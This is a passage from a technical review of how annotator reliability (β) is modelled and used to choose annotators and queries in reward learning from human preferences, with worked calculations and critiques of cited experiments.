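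Real differences between fields can be this large. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with a doctorate in the field or working towards one scored 65%, while skilled people from outside it scored 34%, even though they spent over 30 minutes on average and had full web access. If we treat each answer as a Boltzmann choice in which the three wrong options are equally bad, the experts' β is about four times the outsiders'. But the question writers tried to write questions that outsiders could not answer even with a search engine, so the ratio should be smaller on everyday material.

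### β as a function of the query

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, replace the number β with a function. Annotator j has a function β_j(A, B) that gives their reliability on that particular pair, and

P(A over B) = σ(β_j(A, B) × Δ).

All annotators still share one reward. The items in this paper are short clips of a simulated robot. If d numbers describe each clip, a pair is a point x with 2d coordinates. Each annotator has a centre c, the kind of pair they judge best, and their reliability falls away from it in a bell curve:

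β_j(A, B) = a × exp(−‖b(x − c)‖²).

Here a is the peak reliability, and b sets how quickly reliability falls in each direction. The published formula omits the minus sign. Without it, β would be lowest at the centre and grow without limit further out, so every annotator would be least reliable in their own speciality. The accompanying text calls the function a Gaussian kernel and describes regions where everyone's β is low, both of which require the minus sign.

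Daniels-Koch and Freedman set a to 1. At the centre, β is then 1, and for a gap of 3 the annotator picks the better clip 95% of the time. At a scaled distance of 1, β falls to 0.37 and the annotator picks the better clip 75% of the time. At a distance of 2, β is 0.02 and the rate is 51%.

Each annotator needs 4d + 1 numbers, with 2d for the centre c, 2d for the widths b and one for the peak. If the order of the clips doesn't matter, the two halves of c must match, and so must the two halves of b, which leaves 2d + 1. The bell curve also assumes that each person has a single speciality, so someone who is good at both medicine and law, but at nothing in between, would need a second peak.

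Some pairs are outside every annotator's expertise. Suppose one item is at the centre of the pharmacist's speciality and the other is two units away, at the centre of the programmer's. Each annotator knows one item perfectly and the other hardly at all, so both have a β of 0.02 on the pair and it makes no difference which of them is asked. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call such pairs inter-domain queries. They should be rarer with language models, where both responses usually answer the same prompt, but a question about the tax treatment of a medical expense could cause the same problem.

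Their experiment used four simulated annotators with evenly spaced centres. They set the widths so that, for every kind of clip, at least one annotator was reliable enough to train a near-optimal agent alone. The learner was PEBBLE, at the time the leading RLHF algorithm for simulated robots. It had to balance a pole on a cart (cartpole) and make a two-legged figure walk (walker). A perfect score on each task is 1,000.

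The experiments compared two ways of choosing the annotator, at random or by picking the one with the highest β for the query, and three ways of choosing the query. Disagreement sampling gives priority to pairs on which several copies of the reward model predict different rewards. Similarity sampling picks clips with similar descriptions, to avoid inter-domain queries. Hybrid sampling combines the two scores. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs.

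| Annotator | Query sampling | Cartpole | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The improvement on the walker is convincing. With disagreement sampling, choosing the annotator by β adds 631 points, nearly seven times the standard error of the difference. On cartpole it adds 360 points, but the runs vary so much that this is only about 1.7 standard errors, and five more runs could easily give a different result. The differences among the three sampling methods are smaller still. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest that similarity sampling hurts on cartpole because the learner gets little information from two similar clips. This is plausible, but the drop from 756 to 580 is less than one standard error.

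The program that chose the annotators had the true β functions that generated their answers. The experiment therefore measures the gain from perfect knowledge of the annotators, and a method that has to estimate β from their answers would presumably gain less. The design also favours selection, because a random choice among four narrow specialists finds the right one only about a quarter of the time. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody would have the true β functions for real people. They propose inferring expertise from how much a person's answers vary across similar queries, or training a neural network to predict β alongside the reward model, but report that their preliminary attempts suggest the problem is hard.

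### One β for each annotator and topic

A simpler model sorts the prompts into topics and gives each annotator one β per topic. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set

P(A over B) = σ(β(j, k) × Δ)

for annotator j and a prompt from topic k. With m annotators and g topics, the model needs m × g values of β. It allows any number of specialities per person, and a pair cannot straddle two topics because the prompt decides the topic. Liu and colleagues write that earlier work, including *The Expertise Problem*, held each annotator's β constant across contexts, but the β function above shows that this is wrong for that paper.

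They fitted the model to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored responses in their own conversations with language models. They derived 42,306 comparisons from the scores and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. The model therefore has 308 values of β, one for each pairing of group and topic. It also has 3,072 weights for the reward, which is a weighted sum of the numbers a pretrained model uses to represent each response. They trained on four-fifths of the data, an average of about 110 comparisons for each β.

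Grouping annotators keeps the number of answers per β reasonable. MultiPref has 41,844 answers, four per pair, from 227 annotators. A separate β for each annotator on each of 22 topics would require estimating 4,994 values from about eight answers each. With eight answers, the standard error on an annotator's log odds of being right is about 0.7, roughly the difference between guessing and being right two times in three. However, a careful and a careless annotator in the same group share one β, so grouping still pools annotators of unequal reliability, though on a smaller scale.

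Liu and colleagues use the fitted values to choose comparisons and annotators together, as the next section describes. They first have to fix the scale, so they set β to 1 for all 14 groups in one reference topic. The scale is ambiguous only by a single common factor, so setting β to 1 for one group in one topic would be enough. Setting it to 1 for the other 13 as well amounts to assuming that every group is equally reliable in the reference topic.

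If that assumption is false, the fit pools everyone's answers in the reference topic and distorts the gaps there. Some of the distortion spreads to the other topics, because all topics share the same 3,072 reward weights. The fitted values also can't be used to choose between groups on reference questions. Choosing a different reference topic could change the results.

β is hard to compare between topics because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. If each topic had its own reward function, each would have its own free scale, and a topic on which everyone looked unreliable might just be one where the responses were close in quality. In this model, only the shared weights link the topics, so the claim that a group is better at law than at music depends on the linear reward being right. Comparing two groups within one topic depends on it much less, and a developer needs only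 that comparison when deciding whom to ask.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, build a similar table for annotators who choose a label from a fixed list. They treat each label as a mixture of the language model's prediction and a uniform random guess, and learn a mixing weight from 0 to 1 for each annotator on each task. The method needs no reference task. On three real datasets whose annotators varied widely, it beat the strongest of the alternatives, which included majority vote and Dawid and Skene's method, by 2.9 points on average. But those tests used a single weight per annotator, and Ghiasvand and colleagues tried the full table only on simulated labels from three annotators on three tasks.

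### One β for each feature

Annotators may also judge one aspect of an item well and overlook another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, model this for a robot that learns how to carry objects. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of features, such as how far the robot keeps a mug from a person and how upright it holds it. Write w(l) for the weight of feature l and D(l) for the difference between the two paths on that feature. Then

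P(A over B) = σ(β(1)w(1)D(1) + β(2)w(2)D(2) + … + β(k)w(k)D(k)),

where k is the number of features. Equal values of β give the ordinary Boltzmann model, and β(l) = 0 means that the person answers as if feature l did not exist.

Suppose path A keeps the mug further from the person, which gains 1 unit of reward, but tilts it, which loses 2. Someone with β = 1 on both features picks A 27% of the time. Someone who overlooks the tilt picks A 73% of the time, although A is the worse path. The models with a single β per answer cannot represent this systematic error. The feature model would also describe a layperson who prefers a fluent but false reply, by using a β near zero for accuracy and a higher one for fluency.

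This flexibility makes the values much harder to estimate. Each β(l) appears only in a product with its weight, so we cannot tell from one person's answers whether they overlooked the tilt or didn't care about it. If several annotators answered the same queries, we could estimate the ratios between their β values on each feature, but the scale of those values would still be undetermined for every feature. Merker and colleagues also let β change from one query to the next.

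| What β depends on | Values of β | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | m | 227 for MultiPref |
| Annotator and position of the pair | m × (4d + 1) | 20 for four annotators and d = 1 |
| Annotator and topic | m × g | 308 for 14 groups and 22 topics |
| Annotator, feature and query | k per answer | 80 for eight features and ten answers |

Ten answers of one bit each are too few to estimate 80 numbers, so Merker and colleagues have the robot assign the values. It uses a method from their earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), to work out from a person's demonstrations which features the person taught poorly. Features the person cared about and attended to vary little between demonstrations, while neglected ones vary widely. The robot then asks the person to concentrate on the neglected features, gives those a common positive β, and sets β to zero for the others.

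They tested this on 12 people, who each answered ten comparisons per task with and without the explanation. The explanation and an informed prior (a starting belief that was uncertain only about the neglected features) each significantly improved the reward the robot learned. In every condition the robot had the correct list of neglected features, so this experiment too used information that a real system would have to infer. The study measured the learned reward and the participants' impressions, not whether people ignored everything else when asked to, so that remains an assumption. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

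In simulations where the person had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. Answers that depend on a single feature contain no information about how to trade it off against the others.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

MultiPref is a good place to start measuring how much β varies between people and subjects, because two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as having a graduate degree in the relevant domain. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

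Chance errors alone could explain most of the 9.2%. Suppose experts and crowdworkers were equally skilled, and each person was right 82% of the time. Two people would then agree on the right answer 67% of the time and on the wrong one 3%. Leaving ties aside, two such groups would name opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where both were unanimous. Jha also found a reversal rate of 8.5% between two groups of experts on another dataset, MT-Bench. The MultiPref figure is therefore weak evidence of a difference in expertise, and there is no answer key to establish which group was right more often.

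The two experts also disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time across the whole dataset, so a single β for "experts" would hide a good deal of variation. The choice of group did not change the ranking of the six language models in the dataset, because errors on individual pairs largely cancelled out. Jha estimates that with ten models, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing place.

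Trained and general readers split much more clearly over creative writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 people with graduate training in writing and 516 general readers with a college education to compare excerpts in which human writers and AI models imitated well-known authors. When the models worked from a prompt, the trained readers chose the AI text as better written about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57% (converted from the paper's odds ratios). Agreement within each group, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.41 for the trained readers and 0.08 for the general readers.

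The general readers preferred the AI text well beyond chance, whereas they would have split evenly if their β were near zero, as such low agreement suggests. Under a shared reward, annotators with a positive β should lean the same way on any given pair. The feature model fits better. Trained readers marked down text that an AI detector could recognise, partly because of its clichés, and general readers did not. The general readers may not have noticed the clichés, or they may not have minded them, which would be a difference in taste rather than expertise.

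The split depends on the texts as well as the readers. When Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI text (58% and 70%). *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar change. Expert judges preferred human writing to prompted AI writing 82.7% of the time, 38.7 percentage points more often than lay judges. Fine-tuning cut that difference to 6.7 points. The subject was the same, so a table with one β for "creative writing" could not represent the change.

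The evidence from health advice is less direct. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health. For each subject, ten experts (dietitians or clinical psychologists), ten lay users and GPT-4 chose between two AI responses to every question.

| | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
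| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Lay users with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

If GPT-4 agreed with lay users more often than with experts, the two groups must have differed on some questions. But with 25 questions per subject, the gap between 80% and 64% is only four questions. The experts' reasons are more informative than the percentages. One dietitian rejected a response because it made a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and a psychologist called another harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. In its explanations, GPT-4 often ignored such errors and praised detail. The experts agreed with each other about as often as the annotators in the summarisation study, so a high agreement rate is not a reliable sign of expertise.

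Reliability also varies within a single profession. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), three developers judged each pair of programs, and their majority vote was right 84.9% of the time on which program was correct, 74.9% on which was more efficient and 59.7% on which was more secure. If they erred independently, a single developer was right about 75%, 67% and 57% of the time. That makes β times the gap about four times larger for correctness than for security, though we can't tell from their answers how much of this comes from the developers and how much from subtler differences between the programs. Asking the developers how sure they were would not have helped much, because they reported very high confidence on 19% of the security questions but only 11% of the efficiency questions, where they did better.

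Tools can also change a person's reliability. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that annotators working with a language model matched trusted labels on 87% of objective pairs, compared with 75% for a language model alone. Annotators working without a language model also did worse than those who had one. A β measured under one set of working conditions may not hold under another.

### Effects on trained models

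Reward models trained on specialists' labels do not always do best in the specialists' own field. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to have a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience in software engineering to judge code. The annotators' agreement scores were close to 0.9 in every English-language subset, but Wang and colleagues calculated them after keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarding pairs on which even those diverged widely. The scores therefore reflect the filtering as well as the annotators' skill.

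They also trained reward models on each subset separately. The table shows how often each model picked the better program on two benchmarks.

| Training labels | Number of pairs | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 63.1% | 59.5% |
| Science and technology | 4,918 | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| Code | 8,857 | 65.5% | 54.8% |

The labels from software engineers produced the worst result on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues think this is because they had told these annotators to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmarks test only whether the program works. If so, the annotators were reliable judges of a different reward. The coding part of JudgeBench has only 42 pairs, and the general model leads the code model there by two. The subsets also contain different questions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the annotators from that of the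 questions.

The same difficulty affects larger comparisons of datasets. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares models trained on several sources of human preferences. Models trained on HelpSteer3 improved steadily as the budget grew. Models trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which is built from votes on forum comments, ended up worse than untrained models in every model family. Funny or visible comments attract votes as well as helpful ones, but forum comments also differ in style from an assistant's replies, and either could explain the result. A cleaner test would train two models on the same pairs, one with experts' labels and the other with crowdworkers'. MultiPref contains the labels for this test, but Jha measured only the effect on rankings and AI judges, and only conjectured an effect on reward models.

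## Which annotator's answer carries the most information

Daniels-Koch and Freedman sent each query to the annotator with the highest β, which can waste answers. A flawless annotator who prefers summary A to summary B picks A every time, whether A is slightly better or far better, so the learner finds out only which summary is better. A fallible annotator's error rate also reveals the size of the gap between them. If an annotator with β = 1 prefers A in 62 of 100 independent answers, the learner can infer a gap of about 0.5. If the count is 95, the gap is about 3.

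Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved an extreme version of this. Suppose option A is better than option B under every reward function the learner considers possible. A perfectly rational person always picks A, so the choice reveals nothing about which reward function is true. A Boltzmann-rational person picks A with a probability that depends on the gap in reward between A and B. If every candidate reward function implies a different gap, that probability identifies the true one exactly. The theorem assumes the learner knows this probability. A real learner needs many answers to estimate it, because one answer to a two-way choice carries at most one bit. The effect still appeared in simulations of small decision problems, where, after watching 30 steps of behaviour, the learner inferred the reward better from a Boltzmann-rational person with a well-chosen β than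 from a perfectly rational one.

### How much one answer reveals about the gap

Fisher information measures how much an answer reveals, on average, about an unknown number. If each answer carries information I, the standard error of a good estimate from n answers is about 1/√(nI), so doubling the information per answer reduces the error as much as doubling the number of answers.

Write σ for σ(βΔ), the chance that the annotator picks the better item. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the gap is β(1 − σ) after a correct answer and −βσ after a mistake. The information is the average of the squared slope:

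σ × β²(1 − σ)² + (1 − σ) × β²σ² = β²σ(1 − σ).

A higher β raises the factor β² but lowers σ(1 − σ), which is 1/4 for an annotator who guesses and approaches zero for one who stops making mistakes. With x = βΔ, the information for a given gap Δ is x²σ(x)(1 − σ(x))/Δ². This peaks where x(2σ(x) − 1) = 2, which gives x ≈ 2.4 and σ(x) ≈ 92%. The most informative annotator for a pair is therefore someone who gets pairs with that gap right about 92% of the time. Anyone who is right between 75% and 99% of the time provides at least half of the maximum information.

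The table compares three annotators on a pair with a small gap and a pair with a large one. The last column gives the number of answers needed to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gap.

| Gap | β | Picks the better item | Information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 0.06 | 6,500 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 0.24 | 1,700 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 88% | 1.68 | 240 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 82% | 0.037 | 300 |
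| 3 | 1 | 95% | 0.045 | 250 |
| 3 | 4 | over 99.99% | 0.0001 | 113,000 |

On the close pair, the annotator with β = 4 provides seven times as much information as the one with β = 1. On the wide pair, the same annotator provides about 460 times less, and even the annotator with β = 0.5 is far more useful. (The 113,000 is only a rough figure. This annotator makes one mistake in about 163,000 answers on the wide pair, and the formula for the standard error assumes that there are enough mistakes to count.)

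Real annotators may be on the low side of the peak. Agreement in the summarisation study suggested that each researcher was right about 84% of the time, which implies a βΔ of about 1.7. On pairs like those, a somewhat more reliable annotator would be more informative.

### Choosing the annotator one answer at a time

The formula assumes that the learner already has a fair estimate of the gap. At the start, the learner has not even determined which item is better, and one answer from a careful annotator can settle that. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses one rule for both stages.

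Their learner models each item's reward as a weighted sum of the item's features. It starts with a prior probability for every possible set of weights. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each set by the chance that the annotator would have given that answer if those weights were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' theorem, with the annotator's known β in the likelihood.

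Barnett and colleagues measure how good a belief is in two ways. The mean squared error is the squared distance between a candidate set of weights and the true one, averaged over the belief. The log loss is the negative log of the probability that the belief gives to the true weights. The learner cannot compute either, because it doesn't know the true weights, but it can compute what it expects them to be. For each annotator, it averages the error over its current belief and over both possible answers. It then asks the annotator with the lowest expected error after one answer. This is a greedy rule, because it looks only one answer ahead. (A later section covers planning over several steps.)

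Two small cases show how the choice changes. In the first, the gap between the items is known to be 3, but either item is equally likely to be better. In the second, A is known to be better, but the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. The figures are expected squared errors in the gap.

| What the learner doesn't know | Before asking | After β = 0.5 | After β = 1 | After β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
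| Which item is better | 18 | 10.7 | 3.3 | below 0.001 |
| Whether the gap is 0.5 or 3 | 3.13 | 2.89 | 2.62 | 2.93 |

The greedy rule picks the most reliable annotator in the first case and the one with β = 1 in the second, where even β = 0.5 is slightly better than β = 4. If the annotator with β = 4 picks A, the learner learns almost nothing, because that annotator would probably pick A with either gap. If they pick B, the gap is almost certainly 0.5, but they pick B only 6% of the time.

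Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the learner bell-shaped beliefs of various widths. The best β was high when the belief was broad or centred on zero, and lower when the belief was narrow and had already settled the order. They also warn against a measure from earlier work on choosing questions, which scores an answer by how much of the belief it rules out. A higher β always rules out more, but the remaining belief is not necessarily more accurate.

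They prove that the learner's belief converges on the true weights as the number of random queries grows, if every β is positive and finite and the prior does not exclude the true weights. The proof compares the true weights with any rival set. Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the true weights by the ratio of the probabilities that the two sets give that answer. The log of this ratio is positive on average whenever the two sets predict different choice probabilities, so the odds grow without limit. An annotator with β = 0 adds no information, because every set of weights predicts a 50% chance. A flawless annotator (infinite β) cannot distinguish two sets that rank every pair the same way. The proof also works for a learner that picks annotators at random, so it is not evidence that the greedy rule learns faster.

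The evidence for that comes from a simulation of restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had three features: cleanliness from 1 to 10, spiciness from 1 to 10, and whether it suited vegans. The simulation drew the three true weights at random between −10 and 10. The 21 simulated annotators had values of β evenly spaced from 0 to 4. In each run, the learner compared 100 random pairs of restaurants, and Barnett and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times with new weights. The greedy rules beat always asking the annotator with β = 4, always asking the one with β = 1, and choosing at random. The versions that minimised squared error and log loss each did best on the measure they minimised. The β of the chosen annotator fell over the course of a run, as the learner moved from establishing the order of the restaurants to measuring the gaps between them.

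The gaps in this simulation are very large, typically about 30, because weights go up to 10 and features can differ by 9. On a pair with a typical gap, the annotator with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero, is right 99.8% of the time, while the ideal β under the formula is about 0.08. Almost all annotators in the pool are therefore more reliable than the ideal, so the less reliable ones have an unusually good chance of being the most informative. If the annotators were about as accurate as real ones, choosing whom to ask would presumably have a smaller advantage over always asking the best annotator.

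### Choosing the question and the annotator together

Barnett and colleagues drew their pairs at random to isolate the effect of choosing the annotator. Liu and colleagues, whose model gives each annotator one β per topic, let the learner choose both the annotator and the pair. The learner can then get more information from a careful annotator by showing them a closer pair.

With several weights to learn, the information becomes a matrix. Let z be the list of differences between the two responses' features, so that the gap is the weighted sum of the entries of z. One answer contributes

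β²σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)) × zzᵀ,

where zzᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in z. The first part is the information formula from above, and the table records which combinations of weights the question tests. The learner adds up these contributions over all its answers. If every question so far has tested the same combination, the learner still knows nothing about the others, and the determinant of the matrix is zero. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights around the estimate. A set of questions and annotators that makes the determinant as large as possible is called D-optimal.

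The ideal set depends on the true weights, so the algorithm proceeds step by step. It fits the weights to an initial set of answers. It then considers every available question with every annotator, uses the current weights to estimate the gap, and calculates how much the answer would increase the determinant. It puts the best question to the best annotator, refits the weights, and repeats until the budget runs out. If H is the matrix so far, the answer multiplies its determinant by

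1 + β²σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)) × zᵀH⁻¹z.

The term zᵀH⁻¹z is large when the learner has little information about what the question tests, and it does not depend on who answers. For a fixed question, the learner can therefore choose the annotator using the information formula alone, with the estimated gap in place of the true one. When choosing questions, the learner also favours small gaps, where the most reliable annotator is the most informative. It therefore needs unreliable annotators less than a learner that must use the pairs it is given.

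Liu and colleagues first prove that the annotator with the highest β is not necessarily the most informative, because β² rises with β while σ(1 − σ) does not. The proof establishes that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. Their second theorem covers choosing questions and annotators jointly. As the number of answers T grows, the errors in the estimated weights, multiplied by √T, approach a normal distribution whose covariance has the smallest determinant that any choice of questions and annotators can achieve. Choosing only the questions or only the annotators does no better and usually does worse, because the joint choice includes those policies as special cases. The theorem does not quantify the difference, which depends on the annotators and questions available.

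Their main simulation had 20 annotators and five topics, with every β drawn at random between 0 and 2. The learner chose 1,000 comparisons from a pool of 10,000 to estimate five weights. To reduce computing time, Liu and colleagues also tested selecting comparisons in batches and refitting the weights only after each batch. One run took 1,001 seconds with single selections and 18 seconds with batches of 100. In the table, generalised variance is the determinant of the covariance of the estimated weights, in units of 10⁻¹¹, and the error is the average distance from the true weights.

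| What the algorithm chose | Generalised variance, one at a time | Error, one at a time | Error, batches of 50 | Error, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and annotator | 5.6 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| Question | 41 | 1.48 | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| Annotator | 2,571 | 2.16 | 2.11 | 2.21 |
| Neither | 190,035 | 3.30 | 2.96 | 3.32 |

The differences in generalised variance overstate the gains. With five weights, doubling the number of answers divides the determinant by 2⁵, or 32, so its fifth root is a fairer measure. By that measure, choosing the questions was equivalent to collecting 5.4 times as many random answers, choosing the annotators to 2.4 times as many, and choosing both to 8.1 times as many. Choosing both was therefore about 1.5 times as effective as choosing only the questions.

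With batches, that extra benefit is hard to distinguish from noise. Random selection doesn't depend on the batch size, yet its error ranges from 2.96 to 3.32 across the three columns. The errors are also large in absolute terms. The true weights are only 1.12 from zero, so setting every weight to zero would have given a smaller error than any of the methods, although it could not have ranked anything.

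The simulation did little to test the first theorem. The gap Δ between the two options was typically about 0.25 and no β exceeded 2, so βΔ was usually 0.5 or less. This is far below 2.4, so the most reliable annotator was nearly always the most informative. The comparison also omits the policy of always asking the most reliable annotator, which Barnett and colleagues did include. The gains from choosing annotators probably came from avoiding unreliable ones.

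Liu and colleagues also compared annotator pools with β between 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 0 and 3. The pool with the widest range gave the best decisions, which they attribute to the greater choice of annotators. But that pool also had the best annotators and the highest average β, so the result may only show that better annotators help.

### The test on PRISM

In their main test on language-model data, Liu and colleagues allowed the learner 5,000 comparisons from PRISM and used the β values they had fitted for 14 groups of annotators and 22 topics. To measure the effect on decisions, they had each reward model pick the best of the two to four responses to a question, then averaged the scores people had given its picks.

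| What the algorithm chose | Average score, batches of 50 | Average score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and annotator | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotator | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Question | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both gave the best score at each batch size, and Liu and colleagues report that its lead over every alternative was statistically significant. It beat random choice by 1.0 point with batches of 50 and by 0.5 with batches of 100. The size of the lead is uncertain, though, because random choice scored 0.6 points higher with batches of 100 than with batches of 50, and batch size should not affect a random policy. Choosing only the questions did worse than random choice, whereas in the simulation it brought most of the gain.

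The advantage was clearer on RewardBench, a separate set of tests for reward models. With batches of 50, the reward model trained using the joint choice scored the better response higher in 91% of the easy general comparisons, against 79% for random choice. On code in six programming languages, the averages were 59% and 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

Liu and colleagues do not state whether the learner received recorded or simulated answers. In PRISM, each person scored only the responses in their own conversation, so if the algorithm picks someone from another group to judge a comparison, the dataset contains no answer from them. The experiment could have let the algorithm choose only among recorded answers, in which case choosing a question also fixes the annotator, or it could have simulated the missing answers from the fitted model. Liu and colleagues write that the preference follows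 the Boltzmann formula with the annotator's β, which suggests simulation but could also describe the model they fitted.

If the experiment used simulated answers, it did not test whether people in the chosen groups would answer as the model predicts. The simulated answers would also contain information from the whole training set, because the weights used to generate them came from that set. If the experiment used recorded answers, the algorithm selected existing conversations and never assigned a question to anyone.

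The budget of 5,000 also excludes the data used to estimate β. Liu and colleagues estimated β values from existing preference data before selection began, and the training set held about 33,800 comparisons. A developer with that many answers could train on all of them. The method would save money only if the β values remained useful for later rounds of questions.

The theory applies only loosely to an experiment of this size. The reward has 3,072 weights, and each comparison tests one combination of them, so the determinant is zero until the learner has at least 3,072 answers, which is more than half of the budget. Until then, the algorithm must add a small artificial term to the matrix. The theory also assumes that only the final layer of the reward model changes. For models that train all their layers, Liu and colleagues suggest an approximation based on how the reward responds to small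 changes in the parameters. In their later survey for statisticians, they note that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are.

A second experiment used three language models as annotators, which avoided missing answers because a model can answer any question. It drew 40,000 comparisons from each of two other datasets, one from Anthropic and the other UltraFeedback. The joint choice again predicted the held-out preferences best. This is a cleaner test of the algorithm, but language models may make quite different mistakes from people.

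### What a flawless annotator can teach

The argument for less reliable annotators began with a single pair of items. When many pairs share features, a flawless annotator's choices reveal much more than how the items rank. Suppose that summaries differ only in length and number of factual errors. If a flawless annotator accepts 30 extra words to avoid one error, but not 40, then one error is as bad as 30 to 40 extra words. A few more pairs would narrow the range. The learner can thus find the relative weights of errors and length without seeing any mistakes by the annotator, and these weights determine the relative sizes of all the gaps in quality between summaries.

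Only the overall scale remains unknown, because doubling every weight would leave the order of every pair unchanged. For most purposes this doesn't matter, since the scale doesn't affect which response a reward model prefers, and developers can compensate for it in the second stage of training by adjusting the penalty for drifting from the starting point.

Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, worked out how many answers a learner needs when it has to find only the relative weights. They fixed the length of the list of weights at 1 and drew the features from a normal distribution, which makes the typical gap about 1. With d features and a permitted error of ε, the number of answers grows as

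- d/(β²ε²) when β is below about 1,
- d/(βε²) when β is between about 1 and 1/ε,
- d/ε when β is above about 1/ε.

These expressions leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between them are meaningful. For an error of 0.05, or about 3 degrees in the direction of the weights, they give 1,600 answers per feature at β = 0.5, 400 at β = 1, 100 at β = 4 and 20 at any β of 20 or above. Careful annotators do so well because random pairs include some very close ones, and reliable answers to those determine the weights precisely.

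In the restaurant simulation, squared error and log loss both penalise a learner for getting the overall scale wrong, which is the one thing a flawless annotator cannot reveal. The annotator with β = 4 was close to flawless on those pairs. Some, perhaps most, of the greedy rule's advantage may therefore come from learning the scale, which doesn't matter for recommending a restaurant. Barnett and colleagues did not measure recommendation quality. Counting how often each learner picked the better restaurant would show whether the greedy rule also improves recommendations.

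Mistakes are more valuable when items share no features and each has its own reward, a case Barnett and colleagues' method allows for. The learner can then get the order of the items from a flawless annotator's answers, but not how far apart their rewards are. A reward model built on a language model is closer to the case with shared features, because it scores every response with the same weights.

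### When β or the type of error is wrong

A learner that draws conclusions from annotators' mistakes needs to know how those mistakes arise. Suppose it asks an annotator with β = 1 but believes that β = 4. On a pair with a gap of 3, the annotator is right 95% of the time, and the learner infers a gap of 0.75. If it overestimates everyone's β by the same factor, all the inferred gaps shrink by that factor and their ratios stay the same. The choice of annotator also stays the same, because the 2.4 rule depends only on the product βΔ, in which the errors in β and Δ cancel. If the errors differ between annotators, they don't cancel, so the learner gives some answers the wrong weight and may ask the wrong person next.

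Overestimating β usually does more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated people who gave feedback on navigation in small grid worlds. When the learner assumed too high a β, it became overconfident and learned from mistakes as if they were deliberate. If an annotator makes a mistake on a pair with a reward gap of 3, that answer has a probability of 5% under the true reward at β = 1 but only 0.0006% at β = 4, so a learner that assumes β = 4 almost rules out the true reward. Assuming too low a β made the learner more cautious than necessary, which did less harm. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when a good estimate isn't available.

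They also found that choosing well between sources of feedback depends strongly on an accurate β. Their learner chose between kinds of feedback rather than between people. Comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the person was unreliable and less informative when the person was reliable, so a wrong β could make the learner request the wrong kind. They estimated β from 20 answers, five about each of four reward functions that the learner already knew, and the learner then did almost as well as with the true β. The same procedure would be harder with language models, because people would have to judge responses by a reward that someone else had written down exactly.

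Liu and colleagues found that their algorithm's performance stayed stable when it used wrong values of β. They added a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3 to true values between 0 and 2. Because all these errors were upward, the test does not cover a good annotator whom the learner mistakes for a poor one and stops asking. The errors also affected only the choice of questions and annotators, not the fitting of the reward, which is where Ghosal and colleagues found that wrong values do harm. Errors this large reorder the annotators considerably, so if performance barely changed, the exact choice of annotator may not have mattered much in that simulation. This fits the small extra benefit in the earlier table.

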